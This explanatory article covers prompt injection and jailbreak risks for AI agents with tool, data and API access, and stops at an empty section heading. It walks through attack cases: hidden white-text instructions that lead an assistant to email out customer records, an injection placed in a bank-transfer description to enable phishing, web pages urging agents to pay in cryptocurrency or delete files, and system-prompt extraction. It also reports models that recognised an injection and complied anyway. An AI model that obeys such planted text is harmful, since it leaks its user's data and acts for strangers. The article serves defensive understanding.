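# Prompt injection and jailbreak risks for AI agents with access to data sources and APIs

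## What is an AI agent, and what are prompt injection and jailbreaking?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Software around the model carries out the actions, so an agent can search a mailbox, look up a customer or send a message on its user's behalf. Research on agent security deals mostly with two kinds of attack. In a prompt injection, the model follows an attacker's text as if it were a legitimate instruction. A jailbreak gets a model or agent to do what its safety rules forbid. One attack can be both, since "prompt injection" refers to the method of attack and "jailbreak" to the result, but many writers use the terms interchangeably.

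### The agent loop

The word "agent" had no settled meaning until recently. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions from Twitter users before adopting a short one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model. A tool is an operation that outside software performs when the model requests it, and the goal gives the loop a stopping point.

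An AI office assistant might have tools to read an employee's mailbox, query the company's customer database, and send email. The employee asks it to answer a customer who complained yesterday about a late delivery.

1. The surrounding software, which programmers call the harness, assembles the context: all the text and images the model receives at one step. At the top stands the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Here it describes the three tools and forbids sending customer records outside the company. The employee's request follows.
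2. The model generates a tool call, a structured request that gives the name of a tool and the values to use with it. This one asks for yesterday's emails about deliveries.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the context.
4. The model receives the longer context and generates another call, this time for the database record that matches the customer's order number.
5. The harness adds the record. The model now generates a call to send an email, complete with address, subject and text, and the harness sends it.
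6. The model writes a line to the employee to confirm the reply, and the loop ends.

The model has no direct access to the mailbox. It produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. Harnesses commonly check that a tool call has the right format, but an email sending a customer list to a stranger can pass that check. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents leak private data, distinguishes a call's syntactic validity from its semantic authorization. A call is valid if it fits the tool's format, and authorized only if the task, purpose and destination permit both the operation and the information in it.

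By step 5, the model is choosing its next action based on a context that contains the developer's rules, the employee's request, a customer's email and a database record, one after another. A stranger wrote part of this context, and anything in it that an outsider could have written or altered is called untrusted content. An agent that reads email takes in a lot of untrusted content.

### What connects the agent to data

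An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. The assistant's tools send requests to the APIs of the mail server and the customer database. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that show a service on whose behalf a request is made. The assistant uses the employee's credentials, so the mail server accepts its messages as the employee's own.

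Retrieval lets a model use documents that were not in its training data. *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (Willison, 2024) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for fragments relevant to the user's question, adds them to the question and sends everything to the model as one prompt. Many of these systems search by similarity of meaning, so they always return something, even when the best match is poor.

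Agent memory consists of notes that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. A developer can add tools for writing and reading these notes. The office assistant might use them to record that its user likes short replies. Within a session, the growing context already serves as short-term memory.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers previously had to build a separate connection for every new data source. With MCP, a company can put its database behind an MCP server, and any AI application that acts as an MCP client can connect to it. The standard has spread quickly. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the current version, released on 28 July 2026, put downloads of MCP's main software kits at close to half a billion a month.

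### Whose instructions count

An agent needs some order of precedence among all these texts. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, represents the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data (retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, memory, and messages from other agents). The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on.

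They also compiled a ranking of authority from the documents of several AI companies. The model maker's hard rules and safety training come first, then the platform's system prompt, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, MCP tool descriptions and text that a user quotes have no authority. Companies differ on some details, and the ranking is not a formal standard. Its central rule is that text from a lower rank must not override an instruction from a higher one, however official the text sounds. A prompt injection breaks this rule by overriding instructions from the platform, developer or user, whereas a jailbreak targets the model maker's rules and safety training.

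Under this ranking, the office assistant should follow an order from the employee but not the same order in a customer's email. The ranking only describes how a model should behave, and nothing in the context enforces it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that models resolve conflicting instructions through behavior learned in training, with no hard barrier between instructions and data, which makes injection possible.

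### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was given a text to translate but followed an instruction in it instead. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, a long-known attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program without proper safeguards builds a database command by joining its own fixed text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor can type part of a command and have it executed. Applications built on GPT-3 joined their own text to user input in the same way.

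Willison usually gets the credit for the term "prompt injection", but in August 2025 he pointed to an earlier use. In a tweet on 13 May 2022, a user called @himbodhisattva asked whether an equivalent of SQL injection would work on services that wrap GPT-3, and called it a "prompt-injection attack".

These early cases were direct prompt injections, in which the attacker is a user who types a message meant to override the developer's instructions. Researchers distinguish goal hijacking, which makes the application do a different job, from prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its hidden instructions. Users soon did both to a Twitter bot that a recruitment start-up released on 15 September 2022. The bot used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work, and users got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

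The harm in such cases falls mainly on the developer. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone other than the user writes the malicious text, and the application retrieves it. The attacker doesn't need access to the application and can leave the text anywhere the application is likely to retrieve it, such as a web page, a code repository or an email. The victim is then usually the user, who has done nothing unusual. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat search assistant, code-completion engines and test applications built on GPT-4. When Bing Chat was open in the sidebar of the Edge browser, text on a web page could influence the model even if a human reader could not see it. The team also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that, like the office assistant, read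 email, access personal data and send email.

Damianakis and Psounis put both forms into one definition. The attacker looks for a text x that maximises the probability that the model's response R meets the attacker's objective O:

maximise over x: Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether the attack has worked. The injection is direct if x goes into the user's message u, and indirect if it goes into one of the data segments in d. The definition needs a probability because a model can respond differently to the same context on different runs, so an attack that fails once may succeed on another attempt.

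Some attacks have features of both direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe an attacker's website that adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, so that the visitor unknowingly pastes an injection into a chatbot. The injection arrives in the user's message, as in a direct injection, but the user is the victim. It makes more sense to group this with indirect injection, which also fits the ranking of authority, since quoted text has no authority of its own.

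A prompt injection can happen without an attacker. Willison describes a demo chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a witty gerbil. The developer had set it up to search the documentation for one of Willison's programs, and the closest match to the question was a release note containing a sample prompt about a gerbil. The model followed the sample as if it were an instruction, just as it would in a planted attack.

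### Jailbreaks

The term "jailbreaking" spread shortly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when users found that they could get around its content filters, typically by describing a fictional scenario in which the chatbot had no restrictions. Jailbreaking is easy to confuse with direct injection because the attacker in both is normally the user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes them using a set **O** of all the objectives an agent may ever pursue. In a jailbreak, the user's objective lies outside **O**. In a direct injection, it lies inside **O** but conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. For example, helping to make a biological weapon is never acceptable, so a request for such help is a jailbreak. Revealing a company's pricing algorithm would be acceptable in an internal audit, so asking for it where the system prompt forbids it is a direct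 injection. An agent that resists every jailbreak can therefore still be vulnerable to direct injection.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes indirect injection from jailbreaks and direct injection by the source of the command. In a jailbreak or direct injection, an authenticated user issues the command, so the source is legitimate and the problem is the request itself. In an indirect injection, the command comes from someone who has no right to instruct the agent.

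| Attack | Usual attacker | Where the text enters | Aim | Example with the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user's message | Override the developer's instructions | An employee gets it to reveal its system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | Content the agent retrieves | Put the attacker's task in place of the user's | A stranger's email gets it to forward the employee's unread mail |
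| Jailbreak | Usually the user | Any route | Get past a safety rule | An employee gets it to write a fraudulent message to every customer |

### When an attack is both

An attack can fit more than one row of the table, because "injection" describes how an attack arrives and "jailbreak" describes what it does. In a September 2026 review of jailbreaks against agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues treat an attack's entry vector, or route of arrival, and its objective as separate properties. The attack may arrive through a user's prompt, retrieved content, memory, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Its objective may be to bypass a safety policy, hijack a goal, steal data or trigger an unauthorised action. A prompt injection counts as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy of the model or the agent.

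Suppose a customer sends the office assistant a document with white text on a white background. An employee asks for a summary, the assistant opens the file, and the hidden text leads it to email customer records to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection because the text arrived in retrieved content. It is also a jailbreak because the system prompt contains a safety rule against sending such records out. If the hidden text had only led the assistant to flatter the customer in its summary, it would have broken no safety rule, and the attack would be only an injection. A chatbot user who coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt has carried out only a jailbreak, since there was no application or second party whose instructions the text could override.

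Some researchers would classify the stolen records differently. Damianakis and Psounis agree that injection and jailbreak "overlap, but neither contains the other", but reserve "jailbreak" for attacks on the model's own safety training. Under their definition, an attack that breaks only a rule in the system prompt is still just an injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which describes attacks on language models as a sequence of stages, defines jailbreaking more broadly. Injection is the stage that gets the attacker's instructions into the context, and jailbreaking is the later stage that frees the model from its constraints, including those in the system prompt. The wider definition in Mia and colleagues suits agents better, because much of what an agent must never do depends on the company that uses it and the data it can reach, and a model maker cannot train all of that in beforehand.

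Tools also change what counts as a successful jailbreak. With a chatbot, checking the answer is enough. Mia and colleagues separate jailbreaks of the final response from unsafe behaviour in the agent's planning, memory or tool use, because an agent can behave unsafely even when its final response is harmless. For example, the office assistant might send the records at step 5 and then give the employee a good summary of the document.

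The distinction between the two attacks matters to anyone buying protection. In March 2024 Willison warned that a detector trained on known jailbreaks may stop a user from coaxing a napalm recipe out of a model but miss an email that asks an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. Nothing in that email's wording marks it as an attack, since the employee could have typed the same request for good reasons.

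## Why do language models obey instructions found in data?

The office assistant's model receives the developer's rules, the employee's request and a malicious email as passages in one long text. No separate part of the model handles instructions. Training makes the model more likely to follow some passages than others, but attackers can look for wording on which that training fails.

### A single sequence of tokens

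A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The sequence holds the whole context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that this includes even the model's own earlier answers and reasoning. The model receives the separate turns shown in a chat window as one continuous string.

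Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The word "send" starts out with the same vector whether it comes from the system prompt or from a stranger's email. A mechanism called attention then combines information from different positions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write the result at the position where the model makes its next choice as a sum of two parts:

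h = Σ (trusted tokens) αⱼvⱼ + Σ (untrusted tokens) αⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from token j, and αⱼ is its attention weight. Setting every weight in the untrusted part to zero would stop all injections, but then nothing in the email would affect the office assistant's reply, so it could not answer the customer.

### What role markers do

Providers' software labels the sequence with special tokens that mark where the system prompt, a user message or a tool result begins and ends. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of agent harnesses, describes two ways that training gives these role markers influence over the model. Providers deliberately train models to prioritize higher-ranked roles, and ordinary training data reinforces the habit because, in recorded conversations, the text that follows a system prompt nearly always complies with it.

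Nothing in how the model works prevents text marked as a tool result from affecting its next action. Pant and colleagues point out that the markers belong to the same vocabulary as other text, so a copy of a marker in untrusted content has the same starting vector as a real one. A harness can filter out such copies, but the model may still mistake the role of correctly marked text.

Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then marked user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The probe still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" never more than 20%. In the model's internal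 state, text that sounded like a user largely counted as user text, even when it was marked as tool output.

The probe's scores also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the hidden command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where the command had the lowest "user" score and 70% in the group with the highest. The same method may explain why long system prompts become less effective. The "system" score falls with distance from the start of the context, and inserting more system markers did not restore it. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may separate roles better.

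### The comparison with SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that comparing the two problems is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a known cure. Programmers learned long ago how to prevent SQL injection, and David C had met many security professionals who assumed that prompt injection was similar.

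Suppose a shop's website lets customers type an order number to see the status of a delivery. SQL injection is possible if the database receives the program's command and the customer's text joined together, because it then parses both at once: it applies the grammar of SQL to work out which parts are commands and which are values. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the two parts separately:

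1. The program sends a command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`.
2. The database parses the command and settles what it will do: compare one column with one value and return the status.
3. The program supplies the customer's text as the value.
4. The database looks for an order with that number. If the text contains SQL, the database looks for an order whose number is that odd string, and finds none.

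The command is parsed before the customer's text is used, so nothing in that text can change the command. This protection works equally well against new attacks because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

A language model has no equivalent of step 2. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can write a prompt with a blank for the customer's email, but the model receives the filled-in text and computes its next action from all of it. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. The line is data to the recruiter, but it can affect the score just as the recruiter's instructions do.

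Another difference is that the database only has to match the order number, whereas the office assistant has to interpret the email. If the customer asks for a replacement to go to a new address, the employee may well want the assistant to act on that request, even though it came from an outsider. Ignoring every request in an email would make the assistant much less useful, but to decide which requests to act on, it has to judge what the employee wants.

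Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an attack in which data written to a computer's memory ends up running as code. Ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory, but over about three decades engineers contained the problem with several layers of defence, including processors that block the execution of memory marked as data. This precedent is encouraging because it suggests that engineers can add an enforced boundary to a system that began without one. Today's standard language models have no such boundary between instructions and data.

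David C instead compares language models to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit the likelihood and impact of an attack, since they cannot count on removing the flaw.

### Training models to rank instructions

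To address this problem inside the model, model makers mainly train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. OpenAI researchers introduced the hierarchy in 2024 with three levels: system, user and tool. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicting instructions. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user.

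Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's newer training method, define the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting from the highest rank down. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

For the office assistant, the developer's rule excludes every response that would send customer records outside the company. The employee's request limits the rest to those that answer the complaint. If the email contains an instruction to send the customer list, none of the remaining responses would follow it, so the model should ignore it.

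However, the formula doesn't block every injected instruction. An email might ask the assistant to send a stranger a second message that contains no customer records. This conflicts with neither the developer's rule nor the employee's request, so a model following the formula would comply. Agents need the stricter rule in Damianakis and Psounis's ranking, which gives tool results no authority.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on deliberately simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word in every answer. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested them on it during training and revised them based on the results. A short program checked each response, and GPT-5-Mini received a reward if it had followed the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden,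 and refusing these counted as a failure. Without such tasks, a model can score well by refusing too much.

After the training, the new model resisted every attack in a fixed internal test of prompt injection. But paid human attackers who could revise their attempts still succeeded on 11.7% of the simpler training tasks, down from 36.2% before the training. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, likewise report that leading models often violate the hierarchy when instructions from different roles conflict.

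These failures come from the way the model learns the rule. It generalises from examples, and may not apply the rule to a phrasing, language or format that the examples did not cover. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, even ones very similar to its training data. A conventional access check, by contrast, compares a user's identity with a list of permissions, so the wording of the request makes no difference.

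According to Ye and colleagues, a model might learn from such examples to identify tool output and ignore any commands in it, which would also work against new attacks. Or it might learn to recognise familiar attacks, such as requests for password files, and remain vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Either way, it would score equally well on a test of known attacks. Ye and colleagues conclude from their probes and from the success of adaptive attackers that current models rely mainly on recognising familiar attacks.

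### The argument that the flaw is permanent

Pant and colleagues turned the case for permanence into a formal argument. It concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. They ask whether a model can guarantee that these decisions never change merely because someone has rewritten untrusted content in a different form with the same meaning. The argument has four premises:

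1. **Trusted and untrusted text share one representation.** Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.
2. **The model cannot recover the source of text with certainty.** If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.
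3. **Untrusted text affects the model's decisions.** It has to, or the model could not use it.
4. **Training covers only finitely many wordings.** The number of ways to express the same content is practically unlimited.

No defence working only inside such a model can therefore guarantee perfect protection. The second premise is the most open to dispute. The same words can appear in text from different sources, but a model also uses their position and context, so its internal states might in principle separate the sources completely. Pant and colleagues assume that they do not, and support this assumption with measurements on one model of 8 billion parameters. Their conclusion that protection must fail on some input is also too strong, because a model may handle untested inputs correctly even without a guarantee.

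*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a narrower result about filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. No such filter can make similar changes to similar prompts (continuity), leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. Let f(x) measure how unsafe the response to prompt x is, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. Suppose a series of safe prompts approaches a prompt for which f(x) = τ. The filter leaves each safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the prompt they approach unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe. The theorem assumes that prompts form a connected space, and it does not cover training, changes to the model's design, blocklists or checks on the output.

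Practitioners have reached similar conclusions. David C thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection, because models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering, where attackers keep adapting.

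Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, made a more limited claim in June 2026. Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, because models process their input as a single token sequence and have no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A future architecture could still enforce them. Pant and colleagues exempt such designs from their theorem, including models that process trusted and untrusted text separately and systems in which software outside the model authorises each tool call. One experimental design, ASIDE, already gives instruction tokens and data tokens different vectors from the first layer on.

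### No guarantee does not mean a high attack rate

The arguments above support the claim that nobody can guarantee that a model built like today's will resist every possible injection. People in this debate often confuse that with the claim that injections will keep succeeding often, which these arguments do not support.

A guarantee would mean that the chance of success is zero for every text an attacker could write, whereas an attack success rate is an average over the texts that attackers actually try. An effective text may exist but be so rare or so hard to find that almost every attempt fails. The four premises don't establish how hard it is to find one. In Pant and colleagues' own small experiment, two open models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques.

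Attack success rates have fallen. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, cites a benchmark on which attackers' chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, though he accepts that prevention is impossible in the general case. OpenAI expects real-world risk to keep falling but doubts that anyone will fully solve the problem.

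A public challenge in 2026 illustrates both claims. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that model makers' training has made attacks much harder, but still advised against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts were a random sample of future attacks, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But this estimate doesn't apply to attackers more skilled than those who entered the challenge.

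Even a very low attack success rate may be too high for an agent that strangers can contact freely. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who sends 3,000 emails has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A correctly parameterised database query would keep the attacker's text out of the command on all 3,000 attempts. David C advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

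## Why are agents attractive targets compared with conventional software?

An attacker who can steer an agent can use its tools and credentials without finding a mistake in anyone's code, and the agent's maker can't remove the weakness with an update. But prompt injections often fail, while a good attack on a conventional flaw can work every time. Evidence from 2026 shows many attempted injections and growing interest among criminals, though most attempts are still crude.

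### An agent and an ordinary program compared

Suppose the company used a conventional program instead of the office assistant. The program finds the order number in each complaint, looks up the delivery and sends a standard reply. A programmer set these steps in advance, so a customer's message can't give the program a new task unless the code contains a mistake. An attacker has to find such a mistake and write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it.

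| | Conventional application | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Finding a coding mistake and writing an exploit, or obtaining someone else's | Ordinary prose is enough for an attempt, but wording that works may take much testing |
| Access gained | Whatever the flawed program can reach, sometimes a whole machine | The agent's tools and credentials, often for several services |
| Victims of one planted text | Usually none, because the program treats the text as data | Potentially every agent that retrieves it |
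| Ease of patching | An update removes the flaw wherever someone installs it | The maker can block particular attacks, but the underlying weakness remains |
| Reliability | Often works every time on an unpatched system | Varies between models and between runs |

Trying an injection takes almost no technical skill. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test attack on the assistant of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and puts the injection in the description field. When the victim later asks about recent transactions, the assistant retrieves the description and can then be used for a personalised phishing attack. The attacker only has to make the transfer, and needs neither malware nor access to the victim's phone. Vissers and Van hamme had to craft the text carefully, so writing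 an injection that works is harder than delivering one.

Conventional attacks are also getting easier. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), attackers can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit within hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to only a few organisations, produced a working exploit on the first attempt in about 83% of cases. Prompt injection's advantage in ease is therefore smaller than it was when only experts could write exploits.

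Conventional exploits can give an attacker deep access to one machine. For example, Check Point Research's weekly bulletin *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) reported in early July 2026 a Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a computer. An agent's access is often shallower but broader, because its credentials may give access to several services. Even a mailbox can be enough to take over other accounts, since many websites send password-reset links by email. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who asks an assistant to forward such emails. Check Point Research considers AI-powered browsers especially exposed because they act on websites where the user has already logged in.

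One text on a public web page can affect many agents, and the attacker doesn't need to know who runs them. The €0.02 transfer, by contrast, reaches only one customer. Conventional exploits can also have many victims. Check Point Research reported that a flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models, left about 300,000 servers leaking prompts and keys. But a firewall can keep strangers away from a server, while injections can arrive through channels a company has to keep open, such as the inbox it uses to hear from customers.

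Agents compare worst with conventional software on patching. Willison lists 17 leaks that researchers found in AI products between April 2023 and June 2025. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave, but the models could still mistake data for instructions. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve this problem once and leave it behind. Updating a conventional program removes the flaw, but only where someone installs the update. Attackers got into Latvia's state forestry company through a system that had gone unpatched for two years, according to the next week's *Threat Intelligence News*. The maker of an online agent, by contrast, can update it for every user at once.

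Conventional exploits are more reliable than prompt injections. A public exploit for the Linux flaw works reliably on vulnerable systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested 100 injections from real websites on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the affected pages, presented in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. It was highest for pages reduced to plain text, which removes clues that a passage was hidden from human readers. The models had no tools and most of the injections were crude, so a skilled attack on a real agent could succeed much more often.

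### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its privileges. The idea comes from a case the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988, involving a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

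The operating system verified that the compiler had permission to write the file, but it could not check whose request the compiler was carrying out.

The office assistant can be a confused deputy in the same way:

1. A stranger wants the company's customer list. The stranger can't log in to the database or send email as an employee, but can write to the company like any customer.
2. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's complaints. The stranger's email, which contains an injection, enters the context.
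3. The assistant generates a tool call for the customer list. The database checks the employee's credentials, which permit the request, and returns the list.
4. The assistant generates another call to email the list to the stranger. The mail server checks the employee's credentials and sends the message.

Both checks correctly confirm that the employee may read the list and send email, but neither tool call shows that the request originated with a stranger.

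The compiler can avoid the problem fairly simply by opening a user's output file with that user's permissions and its own statistics file with its own. The equivalent rule for the assistant would be to use the sender's permissions for any action that an email prompts. But the model computes each tool call from the whole context, so the surrounding software can't be sure which text prompted it. The rule would also block legitimate work. A customer who complains about a late delivery has no permission to query the database, yet the employee wants the assistant to look up that customer's order.

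This is why valid credentials are a poor test of whether a tool call is authorised in Dong and colleagues' sense, which requires that the task and destination permit it. It also means the damage depends heavily on what the employer lets the assistant do. Check Point Research goes further and treats indirect injection as a problem with how companies set up their systems, not as a flaw in any one model. The setup does largely determine how much damage a successful injection can do, but the model affects how often injections succeed.

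### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test of whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. The agent is at risk if it combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside world.

The office assistant has all three. It can read customer records, it receives email from strangers, and it can send email to anyone. Each ability is there for a good reason, and an email tool alone can provide all three. Willison is particularly concerned about MCP because it encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. Each supplier may have built its own tool carefully, but none controls which other tools the user adds.

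**Without private data**, an attacker has nothing confidential to steal. But suppose the company disconnects the customer database and lets the assistant read only a public enquiries inbox. An injection could still get it to send fraudulent messages from the company's address, or to try to spend money if it had a payment tool. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, an attack that doesn't depend on access to private documents.

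**Without untrusted content**, outsiders have no text in which to plant instructions, so indirect injection stops, whether its aim is theft or deletion. The employee could still misuse the assistant through a direct injection or jailbreak, and the assistant could still follow instructions in a harmless document by accident, as in the gerbil case. Untrusted content is the hardest of the three elements to remove from an agent that handles customer email, and it is easy to miss. A bank's transaction records look like the bank's own data, but in the €0.02 attack another person had written the description. The company's customer database may also contain names and delivery notes that customers typed.

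**Without outward communication**, the assistant can't send stolen data to the attacker. The company might let it draft replies but leave an employee to send them. The company would also have to close less obvious channels, because, as Willison points out, an image request or a link that the user clicks can carry data out. Even with those channels closed, an injection could lead the assistant to give the employee false information, or to delete or alter records if its tools allowed that. Google, for example, found web pages that instructed AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer.

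Willison's test therefore covers data theft but not all the harm an injection can do. An injection can also destroy data if the agent reads untrusted content and has a tool that can delete things. The office assistant described so far can only query the database. If the company adds a tool for removing duplicate customer records, a stranger's email could lead to deletions even if the assistant can't communicate with outsiders.

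### Ordinary flaws around the agent

Agents also inherit the flaws of the conventional software they use. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on a test investment assistant made up of three cooperating agents, with tools to read the web, run code and query a database of customers' portfolios. Unit 42 built the assistant in two agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and ran the same nine attack scenarios on both versions. Most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, configuration errors and unsafe tools, and had little to do with the choice of framework.

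In one scenario, a user got the assistant to pass an SQL injection to its database tool and extracted the contents of a table. Although a language model wrote the tool call, the flaw was a familiar one in how programs handle database input. A parameterised query would keep the attacker's text out of the command, as it does in conventional software.

In another scenario, a user obtained a different customer's data by changing the reference to a record. This attack relied on broken access control, a failure to check whether someone may see or do what they have requested. If the office assistant's database tool had this flaw, an employee could ask for another department's record and receive it. Even a model that resisted every injection could pass this request to the tool. For this scenario, Unit 42 recommends only testing the tool for vulnerabilities, whereas for the other eight it also lists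 stricter prompts and content filters.

Such flaws seem common. Check Point Research found security weaknesses in 40% of the 10,000 MCP servers it reviewed, though the figure does not distinguish minor weaknesses from serious ones.

### Why an attacker might choose another target

An attacker who sends a malicious email rarely knows which tools the recipient's agent has, what its system prompt forbids or whether a person approves its messages. These details can matter. Unit 42's two investment assistants had the same instructions, models and tools, but the team still worded its inputs differently for the two frameworks. Check Point Research reviewed attacks from late 2025 and found that the most common goal was to extract the system prompt, which can reveal an agent's tools and rules. This is consistent with attackers often lacking such information. The problem is smaller with a mass-market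 product, because attackers can open an account and practise on their own copy.

Failed attempts can also give an attacker away. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed commercial models followed the injection in 0.6% of runs but pointed it out in 25.1%. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that the model flags it. If an attacker repeats independent attempts until one of these happens, the chance that success comes first is roughly

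p / (p + q)

If an attacker keeps sending injections until the model follows or flags one, the chance that it follows one first is about 2% for the closed models and about 47% for the small models, which followed 4.2% of injections and flagged 4.8%. An attacker would therefore do far better against a company with a cheap, weak model. The calculation assumes that someone reads the warning and blocks the sender, which may not happen when an agent works unattended. A warning also does not always prevent the attack, since in six runs the model recognised the injection and complied anyway.

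Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* observes that criminals have shifted less towards attacking AI systems than many security leaders expected, and suggests that they have little reason to change while targeting people remains so effective. For example, in a breach at the US car insurer AssuranceAmerica, which Check Point Research reported in July 2026, attackers targeted an employee, used compromised credentials to enter the company's systems and stole data on about 7 million people.

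### Injections on the public web

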